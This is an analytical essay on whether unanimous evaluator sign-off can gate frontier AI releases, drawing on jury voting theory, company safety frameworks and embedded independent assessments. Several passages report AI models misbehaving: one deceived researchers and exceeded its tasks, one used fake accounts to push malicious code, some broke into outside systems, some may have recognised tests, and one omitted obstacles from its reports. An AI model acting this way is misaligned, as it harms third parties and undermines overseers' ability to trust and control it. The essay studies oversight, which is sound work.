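When voters act strategically, unanimity releases the dangerous model nearly three times as often as a majority vote does, and it still blocks acceptable models more often. Under a majority vote, nobody has a reason to vote against their own test result, because a vote changes the outcome only when the other four are split evenly.

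The evaluators here have good reason to vote strategically. Because they share the same aims, doing so raises the average utility per candidate from 0.21 to 0.30, if releasing an acceptable model is worth 1 and releasing a dangerous one is worth −1. Majority voting would give 0.47. There is also an equilibrium in which everyone always objects and no model is released, since no single evaluator can change the result by approving.

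The size of the effect depends on the stakes. In the running example, the loss from releasing the dangerous model is three times the gain from releasing the acceptable one. This makes strategic evaluators more cautious, and under unanimity they release the dangerous model 1.8 per cent of the time, less often than under a majority vote. But with ten evaluators, they release it 2.6 per cent of the time under unanimity and 0.2 per cent if six approvals are enough. Feddersen and Pesendorfer prove that as a jury grows, the chance of convicting an innocent defendant falls to zero under a rule that requires a fixed share of the votes short of unanimity, but not under unanimity itself.

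All this assumes that the evaluators vote without talking and that one objection is final. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan, 2000) changes both assumptions. If jurors can take a straw poll before voting and all want the same standard of proof, each has reason to report their evidence honestly. In the example, the evaluators would learn how many tests were clean, and all five would approve if at least three were, so the same models would be released under unanimity as under a majority vote.

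Coughlan also points out that one dissent in a real jury often leads to a mistrial, not an acquittal. A juror's vote then matters both when all the others want to convict and when all the others want to acquit. The second case gives jurors a reason to take their own evidence seriously. Similarly, if a split panel leads to a second review and a model is finally rejected only when every evaluator objects, evaluators have less reason to approve a model despite bad results in their own tests.

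Austen-Smith and Feddersen (2006), in *Deliberation, Preference Uncertainty, and Voting Rules*, show that under unanimity, discussion such as a straw poll can bring out everything members know only if it is common knowledge that they all have the same preferences. Consider evaluators F and G from the earlier section. F accepts a risk of up to 0.5 per cent and G only up to 0.1 per cent. If F finds evidence that raises the estimated risk from 0.05 to 0.3 per cent, F still wants to release the model but knows that G would block it after hearing the evidence, so F has a reason to keep quiet. Majority rule can sometimes support full disclosure even when members are unsure about each other's preferences.

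This makes Coughlan's reply most convincing for a panel whose members clearly agree on what counts as too dangerous. A developer could help by fixing the threshold and requiring evaluators to share test results before they vote, so that disclosure does not depend on F's goodwill. Pressure from the developer could give evaluators other reasons to stay silent.

### Juries in the laboratory

Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, tested the voting theory with groups of three and six. Each group had to decide which of two jars it had been assigned. Each member privately drew a ball whose colour indicated the right jar 70 per cent of the time. Under unanimity, the group could choose the "guilty" jar only if everyone voted for it.

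| Group size | Predicted share voting "guilty" against their own ball | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 31% | 36% |
| Six | 65% | 48% |

Many people voted against their evidence, more so in the larger groups, but in groups of six far fewer did so than the theory predicts. This gap has a large effect on the chance of a wrong "guilty" decision, which is found by multiplying together all six people's chances of voting "guilty". If everyone whose ball pointed to "guilty" voted that way, the predicted behaviour would produce a wrong "guilty" decision in 14 per cent of innocent cases for groups of three and 19 per cent for groups of six. The shares of people who actually voted against their evidence imply about 17 and 7 per cent, so the larger group protects better against wrong "guilty" decisions, contrary to the theory.

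Guarnaschelli and colleagues also found fewer wrong "guilty" decisions under unanimity than under majority rule. They rejected both the hypothesis that people follow only their own evidence and the hypothesis that people play the equilibrium exactly. A model in which people respond to incentives but make mistakes fitted the data better. For a small panel, then, strategic approval probably weakens a unanimity rule without making it worse than a majority vote at stopping dangerous models.

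### More inaction than Bewley predicts, or less

The evidence for more inaction than Bewley's model predicts mainly concerns regret and conflict. Sautua's participants turned down free money when the odds were known, and actuaries charged more when experts gave precise but conflicting estimates. Both tendencies could lead an executive with discretion to hold back an AI model that every evaluator thinks is worth releasing. They matter less under a written rule that releases the model automatically when every prediction is below the threshold.

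Some people move without the unanimous support that Bewley's model requires, which is evidence for less inaction than the model predicts. When the odds were unknown, 39 per cent of Sautua's participants switched for ten cents, and most of those who stayed later accepted a compromise. Some of those who switched may have had a single prior, in which case Bewley's theory also predicts a switch. Strategic voting also reduces inaction, and a written gate does not remove it, because it changes the votes before they are counted.

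A developer without a formal gate may therefore hold back models more often than Bewley's rule requires, or settle for a partial release that the rule would not support. A developer with a strict gate is likely to hold back models less often than the rule would require if evaluators reported exactly what they believed. With a strict gate, an observer would see fewer vetoes but could not tell from the votes alone whether the models were safer or the evaluators had discounted their own alarming results.

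## Can any evaluator block a frontier release today?

No outside assessor appears able to block the release of a frontier model today. Inside OpenAI, a safety group gives advice, executives decide, and a committee of the board can step in. Outside assessors have recently gained access to OpenAI and Anthropic, but only to investigate and publish some of their findings. The European Commission can have a model taken off the market, but it does not approve models before release.

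An evaluator can block a release if it needs their signature as well as everyone else's, which makes the approval rule a unanimity gate. If the evaluator only advises, an executive can overrule them. Where executives have full discretion, the evaluators' predictions do not determine whether the model is released.

### Advice and discretion at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets out how the company handles the most severe risks. In version 2, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, recommends the safeguards a model needs before release. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject these recommendations, so the group has no veto. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decisions. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework, so these roles may change.

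The board committee has more power. OpenAI announced in 2024 that the committee, together with the full board, could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. The directors hold this veto as a body, so a single worried evaluator would first have to persuade them.

The difference between advice and a veto is large even if executives rarely overrule anyone. Suppose a panel clears a model with probability u, and executives release a fraction q of the models it blocks. The model's chance of release is then

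u + (1 − u)q.

In the earlier case of five evaluators with independent errors, u is 42 per cent for the acceptable model and 0.01 per cent for the dangerous one. If executives overrule one block in twenty, however dangerous the model is, the chances of release rise to 45 and 5 per cent. This makes the dangerous model about 500 times as likely to be released. Executives who overruled the panel only on good evidence would do less damage, but they also have commercial reasons to overrule it.

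OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European law, comes closer to a release gate. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model unless the risk remaining after safeguards is acceptable. The risks it covers include a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of harm from cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

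A unanimity gate would also need a probability at which the risk stops being acceptable. The framework contains neither that nor a rule for combining estimates that differ. OpenAI decides whether a model has reached a capability threshold by "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". It then writes a justification for accepting the remaining risk, drawing on recommendations from the Safety Advisory Group and outside experts "as available and appropriate". So OpenAI does not always have to consult outsiders, let alone obtain their consent.

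One of OpenAI's practices resembles Bewley's rule. The company has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a capability threshold without direct evidence that it had, because it could not rule this out. The more dangerous classification works like a status quo, and OpenAI leaves it only if it is confident that the model belongs in the safer class.

However, crossing a threshold leads to stronger safeguards, not necessarily to a hold. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, that Astra was its first model to meet the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI strengthened the safeguards and released GPT-6 Astra that month. Like restricted access in the earlier example, stronger safeguards were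 an option between holding the model and releasing it as it was.

OpenAI's duties are weaker after a release. The company records foreseeable conditions under which its justification might no longer hold. For models covered by EU law, it also commits to act if it later has reason to think that the basis for accepting a model's risks has seriously weakened. It must then reassess those risks and update its report as appropriate. The company may also act to contain an incident, but the framework has no rule that lets a worried evaluator force a withdrawal. The model stays in use until someone at the company decides otherwise, much as it would under Bewley's rule once release has become the status quo.

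OpenAI can also change the rules. The Safety Advisory Group, executives and several senior officers can propose updates to the *Frontier Governance Framework*. The legal department oversees the process, and the board committee oversees material updates. OpenAI must publish these updates and its reasons for them within 30 days. According to Constantin, OpenAI began rewriting the *Preparedness Framework* after Astra came close to the critical cybersecurity threshold. A threshold protects people less if the developer can move it whenever a model gets near, although a rewrite could also make the rules stricter.

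### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the rest of the industry

The review *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025) covered the published frameworks of twelve companies and found final decision and veto rights unclear. It scored the frameworks against 65 criteria from established risk management. The median score was 18 per cent, and Anthropic had the highest, at 34 per cent.

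A unanimity gate would depend on some of the areas where companies scored lowest. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because it relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Most companies also used noncommittal phrases such as "may consider", including on whether to pause development. An evaluator who wanted to object would often have no fixed number to cite and no certainty about who had to heed the objection.

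Anthropic was the only company to describe in detail a position similar to a chief risk officer, which it called the Responsible Scaling Officer. Under the 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, this officer made the final decisions together with the chief executive. If both had to agree, this was a unanimity rule with two members, both of them company officers. The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework required the appropriate corporate governance body to approve the general release of a model with critical capabilities. That body might decide by majority or by consensus. Later revisions may have changed either arrangement.

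| Who | Role | Kind of power |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | recommends safeguards | advice |
| OpenAI's leadership | approves or rejects the recommendations | executive discretion |
| OpenAI's board committee | oversees decisions and, with the full board, can delay a release | veto by a body, not by each member |
| Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer (2025) | make the final decision | joint sign-off, if both must agree |
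| Google DeepMind's governance body (2025) | approves general release | joint sign-off or majority vote, unclear which |

A company's board or chief executive can usually stop a product regardless of its safety policy, so the table probably understates how many people could cause a hold. But having that right does not oblige them to use it when an evaluator predicts too high a risk.

### What the assessors inside OpenAI may do

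Outside evaluators used to work mostly through the same kind of interface as customers. OpenAI has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, the tests covered autonomy, deception, laboratory planning and cyberattacks, among other things. The company describes these tests as a supplement to its own evaluations, so their role is advisory.

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's systems. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), he did so after details emerged of an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire,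 METR and Transluce.

According to OpenAI's announcement, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the first assessments focus on models during training and internal use. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of one kind, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed. Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Neither task includes clearing a particular model for release, although the findings could influence that decision.

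Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot, starting in early December, in which Transluce's staff may examine a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the models' raw reasoning, see some of OpenAI's unpublished alignment tests and review the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether they get it. OpenAI must also approve the people Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

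If Transluce objects to a refusal or a redaction, it can go first to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and then to the board's Safety and Security Committee, or it can approach the committee directly. The committee receives the unredacted report, so a serious warning would reach it. The committee can delay a release, but the terms give Transluce no veto of its own.

Transluce controls the text of its public report, though OpenAI can request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce may reveal whether such restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions, and it will list the access requests OpenAI declined. But it may not publish results about models that are still internal, which includes any model awaiting release. Transluce could therefore criticise such a model publicly only after its release, when public pressure could no longer prevent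 the release.

In September, OpenAI had just released GPT-6 Astra and was planning to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. At that pace, a six-week assessment could easily end after the model's release.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project in which six people will spend four months at OpenAI studying whether models try to subvert the systems that keep them or their successors under control, and whether anyone would notice. Under the terms that Mowshowitz reproduces, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but it cannot ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can make the refusal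 public and explain how it limits the conclusions.

Critics think this falls well short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access is very narrow, that only two of the organisations seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

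### METR at Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has wider access at Anthropic. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun to give a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic says it lets evaluators in, instead of publishing everything, because some of the information could help malicious actors or competitors. It also works with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators.

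Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, but *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto publication of their conclusions. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic had that veto under earlier terms but did not use it.

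Redaction can still leave outsiders with little to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November 2026, states that METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative for them. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing, but they have to trust METR about what that evidence showed.

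The word "veto" in these announcements therefore refers to publication. Anthropic has given up its veto over METR's report without giving METR any power to block the release of its models. At most, METR can publish a conclusion embarrassing enough that executives decide to hold a model back. This may sometimes work, depending on how much the executives fear criticism.

GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (September 2026) recommends that embedded assessments be continuous, that evaluators publish detailed reports at least quarterly, and that there be clear ways to escalate a concern. It examines seven design questions: scope, information gathering, duration, timing, terms of engagement, disclosure and escalation. An escalation route matters most if someone must answer the concern before the release, because if the developer may release while the concern is pending, a slow reply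 has the same effect as a rejection.

### Laws and voluntary commitments

Anthropic has signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Mowshowitz finds it plausible that OpenAI's new assessments fulfil its commitments under the accord. But a company can work with an evaluator and still release a model without waiting for the evaluator's approval. The testing framework under US Executive Order 14409 has not been published, so outsiders cannot tell whether failing its tests would stop a release.

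California, New York and Illinois have state laws on frontier AI. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that also covers their internal use of models, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. A developer that violates its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, though what counts as a violation is legally unclear.

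This gives the wording of company policies some legal weight, but it does little to help an evaluator who can only advise. If OpenAI's leadership rejected a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group, it would be doing something the company's own policy allows. Releasing a model whose risk OpenAI had itself judged unacceptable would be a clearer violation. Even then, the maximum fine of $1 million for a single violation would be small for a company that reportedly considered buying Goodfire, one of its four assessors, for more than $5 billion.

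Companies can show that they comply with the EU AI Act's rules for the riskiest general-purpose models by signing a code of practice. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a risk management framework that meets specified criteria. The directors of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversee these risks for the company.

The Act goes further than the code. Under Article 93, the European Commission may ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and it can fine a provider that refuses. This is the nearest thing to an outside veto. A unanimity rule would require the Commission's approval before release, but the Act does not, so the Commission's silence counts as consent, as it does under a single-veto rule.

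### How often companies act on findings

Evaluators without a veto may still have influence. Stephen Casper and three co-authors tried to measure it in the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026). They gathered 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models.

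The researchers classified 211 of these as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard by the standards of the companies' own frameworks. Of those, 179 met their criteria for significant risk. For 154 of the 179, or 86 per cent, they found no specific and proportionate response publicly documented by the company. To count, a response had to be a step such as changing the model, adding a safeguard or restricting access, and the company had to explicitly attribute it to the finding.

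The true share of ignored findings is probably lower than 86 per cent. A company may fix a problem quietly or without crediting the people who reported it, especially if its own staff had already found it. The study also covers responses of any kind, and many hazards call for a better safeguard rather than a hold on the release. Still, a company that had to satisfy every evaluator before a release would have a strong reason to record how it dealt with each objection. The scarcity of such records suggests that evaluators can seldom block a release.

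The researchers found that governments took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings in policy to some extent, but only one case involved binding action. They compare AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and conclude that formal procedures for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up could make companies respond more consistently. These procedures would help even if evaluators had no veto. For example, a developer could be allowed to reject an evaluator's finding but required to explain why before the release.

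### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI decided in September not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which shows that a company can stop a major release without any outside body forcing it to. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the decision on 28 September. According to a *Wall Street Journal* account summarised in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October and expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. But in internal tests, the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks.

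The phrase "didn't quite meet the bar" implies that OpenAI compared the model with some standard. It doesn't show who set the standard, whether anyone estimated a probability of severe harm, or how many people had to agree. Under version 2 of the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's leadership would have made the decision, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group. The case is therefore good evidence that OpenAI can hold a model back because of its own test results, but not that a single evaluator could have made it do so.

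It is also unclear whether OpenAI's evaluators disagreed. They might all have thought the model too dangerous, or some might have favoured release while others objected. Bewley's theory would need inertia to explain the hold only if they disagreed.

The five-evaluator case shows what each kind of model would make likely. Suppose, as before, that evaluators' errors are independent and typically around a factor of three, and that the threshold is 0.1 per cent:

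| True risk | Chance that all five object | Chance that they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3% | 94% |
| 0.3% | 42% | 58% |
| 0.9% | 89% | 11% |

So such a panel would probably have split over a model that only just missed the bar and agreed to hold one that missed it by a wide margin. If the panelists' errors had a correlation of 0.5, they would agree about a third of the time on a model exactly at the threshold, and half of those agreements would be to release it.

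OpenAI's evaluators seem somewhat more likely to have agreed that the model failed than to have split, but the evidence is thin. The model reportedly deceived researchers, a failure that most safety evaluators would take seriously. OpenAI's phrase "didn't quite" suggests a near miss, and so a split, but a company has reasons to describe a failure mildly. OpenAI could settle the matter by publishing how many of its evaluators thought release was worse than holding, even without their names or test details.

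The hold did not stop OpenAI's releases for long. The company released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, about seven weeks later. Its announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reported that the new model scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, it more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked its work.

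These comparisons are with GPT-6 Astra, the model already in use, so they do not show whether the new model passed the bar that GPT-6.1 Astra had missed. If GPT-6 Astra counts as the status quo, Bewley's rule would allow replacing it only if the new model was better under every prior. An evaluator who thought the unreported obstacles especially dangerous might have disagreed that it was better, unless its benefits outweighed that danger.

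## How do real evaluators' disagreements differ from a set of priors?

Applying Bewley's rule requires a definite probability for the same event from every evaluator, but real evaluators seldom give one. They often answer in words, they work from different evidence, and some have reasons to understate the risk. A release gate that treats every expressed doubt as an objection will block more than Bewley's rule predicts. Pressure on evaluators and tests that falsely reassure all of them make it block less. Some answers are too vague for the rule to yield a prediction until someone decides how to count them.

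### An answer of "low"

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes eight claims about misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) and expresses their likelihood in words instead of probabilities. One claim is that unknown, severe misalignment across all of a model's behaviour is "very unlikely". Anthropic supports it with four further claims of "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", but without numbers nobody can check whether these together justify "very unlikely". Anthropic also raised its overall rating of this risk from "very low" to "low", although it thought the evidence could plausibly still support "very low".

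In October, Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed this part of the report for METR. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

It is unclear whether a unanimity gate should count METR's answer as a clearance. Koessler and colleagues point out that a threshold can be qualitative, such as "only proceed if risk is deemed low", though regulators hardly ever use that kind. METR's answer would pass such a threshold. But evaluators who all say "low" may have very different numbers in mind. In 1964 the American intelligence analyst Sherman Kent described asking his colleagues what odds they had meant by "serious possibility", a phrase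 they had all approved in a report. Their answers ranged from about 20 to 80 per cent.

Asking for a number helps only if the evaluator includes the chance of being wrong. Suppose an evaluator, K, thinks a developer's safety argument is probably sound, in which case the risk is 0.02 per cent. If the argument is unsound, K thinks the risk is 0.5 per cent. K's best guess is therefore 0.02 per cent, but the gate's decision depends on how much K trusts the argument:

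- If K gives the argument a 90 per cent chance of being sound, K's risk prediction is 0.068 per cent. That is below the threshold of 0.1 per cent, so K clears the release.
- If K cannot say how likely the argument is to be sound, K's range runs up to 0.5 per cent, and Bewley's rule blocks the release.
- If K trusts the argument at 90 per cent but thinks the risk would be 2 per cent if it failed, the prediction is about 0.22 per cent, and K blocks the release even though K's best guess has not changed.

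An answer like METR's is compatible with all three, so it leaves Bewley's prediction undefined. A gate could require evaluators to estimate how likely the developer's argument is to fail and how high the risk would be if it did. An evaluator who couldn't give these estimates would count as unable to tell, and therefore as an objector. This rule would follow Bewley's model, but it might block nearly every release, because careful reviewers rarely feel able to rule out misalignment.

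### The same rating for different reasons

METR and Anthropic agreed on the rating and disagreed about why it was right. This doesn't matter for the model under review, but it could matter a great deal for the next one. Suppose a catastrophe can happen only if a model is capable enough to cause one. A developer thinks its model may well be capable enough but is very unlikely to do harm. A reviewer thinks the reverse:

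| | Chance that the model is capable enough | Risk if it is | Risk now | Risk from a successor that is certainly capable enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 50% | 0.08% | 0.04% | 0.08% |
| Reviewer | 0.4% | 10% | 0.04% | 10% |

Both approve the current model, but only the developer approves its successor. The numbers are invented because METR gave none. A full prior would reveal this disagreement in advance because it covers every state of the world. If the release process records only total risk, the disagreement stays hidden, and anyone using those records to predict the next decision would underestimate the chance of a veto.

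The problem is pressing when the reviewer's reassurance rests on an assessment of capability. METR's November paper, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also reports in its full title that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. A clearance could record the assumptions it depends on and expire when they fail. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends this for audit findings in general, because a conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks.

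### Reassurance that arrives after the release

METR has repeatedly accepted Anthropic's conclusions while criticising the arguments for them. In its first review of this kind, METR (2025) agreed that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low. METR (2026) reached the same view of Opus 4.6 in March, but thought several supporting claims were weak. It based its agreement partly on the weeks in which people had used the model without major incidents.

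The clearest case came in May, when METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe from automating research and development. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, and METR objected to its small sample and the framing of its questions, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone. It agreed because of evidence that had appeared since the release, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

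If a gate had required METR to agree before the release that the report established its conclusion, METR would presumably have objected. So a gate that requires evaluators to accept the developer's argument can block models that every evaluator will later consider safe. Some of the missing evidence was a record of uneventful public use, which could not have existed before a release. But METR could have run its own tests beforehand, and a small release might have supplied some of the evidence from public use at less risk.

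In its most recent review in the series, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but judges it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR would therefore clear these models under a unanimity gate based on catastrophic risk, but would block them if the gate required every evaluator to be confident that they were below the early warning threshold. Bewley's rule gives a prediction for each event, but whoever designs the gate has to choose which event it uses.

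### Forecasts that do come with numbers

The Forecasting Research Institute has produced figures closer to what Bewley's rule needs. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), it asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters", people with an excellent record in forecasting competitions, to estimate the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert estimate was 0.3 per cent. This rose to 1.5 per cent if a language model could match a team of top virologists at troubleshooting laboratory work. It fell back to 0.4 per cent if the models also had safeguards and orders for synthetic DNA had to be screened.

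Holding a model back still leaves the world with the baseline risk of 0.3 per cent, so a developer should look at the increase over that baseline, which is 1.2 percentage points without the safeguards and 0.1 with them. Even this increase may differ from the effect of a single release, because a world with such capable models would also differ from today's in other ways.

The study also shows how much the wording of a question matters. Most of the experts did not expect a model to reach this level until after 2030, yet the institute found that one already had. An evaluator who gave a single overall forecast would have put most of the probability on the capability being absent. A gate based on this forecast would have blocked less than one based on a question about the model awaiting release.

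Medians are also a poor guide to what a unanimity gate would do, since the gate depends on the highest forecast. If forecasts are spread by a factor of about three, as in the earlier case of five evaluators, the highest of five is typically about 3.6 times the median, and the highest of 46 about 11 times. For a typical panel to clear a threshold of 0.1 per cent, the median must therefore be below about 0.028 per cent with five evaluators and about 0.009 per cent with 46.

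Older studies found much wider gaps, on much broader questions. In the institute's 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the institute chose 22 people because they disagreed. The median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20 per cent in the worried group and 0.12 per cent in the sceptical group. No gate could use these figures directly, because they concern all AI over several decades, and AI has since changed a great deal. But the two groups' odds differ by a factor of about 200, compared with 20 for evaluators A and E. If a threshold were midway between two such people on a logarithmic scale, a test would have to shift the odds by a factor of 14 to bring them to the same side, compared with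 4.5 for A and E. Bewley's rule predicts long periods of inaction for a panel like this, and a gate would behave as predicted.

The institute has since started the larger Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys several hundred experts. Most of its questions are about the pace of AI progress and its effects on society, so it doesn't supply risk predictions for particular releases either.

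### A range inside one organisation

A set of priors can describe a single evaluator better than it describes a panel. From August to October 2026, METR estimated how much faster Anthropic's models were improving than before. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most of the team settled on about twice as fast, but would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. One analysis of benchmark scores gave 1.9. Under other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, it gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. This is close to what Bewley had in mind, because the evidence gives little reason to pick one number from the range.

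However, METR published one main conclusion even though the team was not unanimous. An organisation that reports its majority view removes some dissent before the gate counts vetoes. Suppose five organisations each have five analysts, who are as accurate as the five evaluators in the earlier case and make independent errors. If all 25 analysts had a veto, the acceptable model would pass 1.3 per cent of the time. If each organisation had one veto and decided by majority vote whether to use it, the model would pass 85 per cent of the time. Colleagues share many of their errors, so the real difference would be smaller. Even so, a gate over organisations should block much less than Bewley's rule applied to everyone's beliefs. The developer would not learn of a worried minority unless organisations had to report dissent.

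### Gaps that survive discussion

Bewley's decision maker updates every prior and discards none, so disagreement can persist indefinitely. The studies of extinction risk found similarly persistent disagreement among people. Participants in the 2022 tournament debated for months, but their views hardly converged. In the 2024 study, the two groups looked for questions about the near future whose answers would change their minds. The answer to one of the best questions they found was expected to close only about 5 per cent of the gap between them, roughly 1 percentage point out of 20.

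Timing seems to explain part of the disagreement. When the institute asked the same people about a wider range of severe harms from AI over the next thousand years, the sceptics' median estimate was 30 per cent and the worried group's was 40 per cent. The two groups were therefore much closer on whether AI would eventually do great damage than on whether it would cause a catastrophe this century. Release decisions concern the next few years, the period over which people like these disagree most.

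In more recent disputes, both sides have seen the same result but disagree about what it means. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with real internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. In one case it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Anthropic and AISI both found it the most aggressive model they had tested, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagree about whether newer models behaved better because training had improved or because the models detected that they were being tested.

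This resembles the earlier example of H and J, who read the same test result in opposite ways. An evaluator who credits the training should lower its risk prediction for the newer models. One who suspects the models recognised the test shouldn't lower it, and might raise it. Mongin's remedy, in which people tell each other what they have seen, can't help here because both sides already know how the models behaved. They need an experiment that separates the two explanations. Until someone runs one, good test results may do little to end a deadlock, and a gate will block about as often as Bewley's rule predicts.

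Discussion can change documents more than beliefs. After criticising Anthropic's February report, METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version. In October, Jurkovic and colleagues made minor changes to their wording and method in response to Anthropic's comments, but did not change their conclusions. A developer can meet an evaluator's objections to a report without changing the evaluator's estimate of the risk, and a gate that depends only on whether the report is adequate would then let the model through.

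### The same test can mislead everyone

Evaluators who disagree in public may still share a source of error. Claude models broke into real outside systems in four incidents during security tests, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) traces all four to tests built by one partner. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. Anyone relying on these tests would have depended on the same faulty set-up.

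Anthropic also missed one such incident at first. It checked about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, then found a fourth in a further set of transcripts it discovered while gathering material for METR, an outside evaluator. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, which turned up the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. That is reassuring, and METR's request clearly helped. But if Claude tends to overlook some kind of misconduct by Claude, every evaluator who trusts this search will miss it too.

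One evaluator may also assess several companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's methods make comparisons easier, but a mistake in them could affect all four companies' decisions at once.

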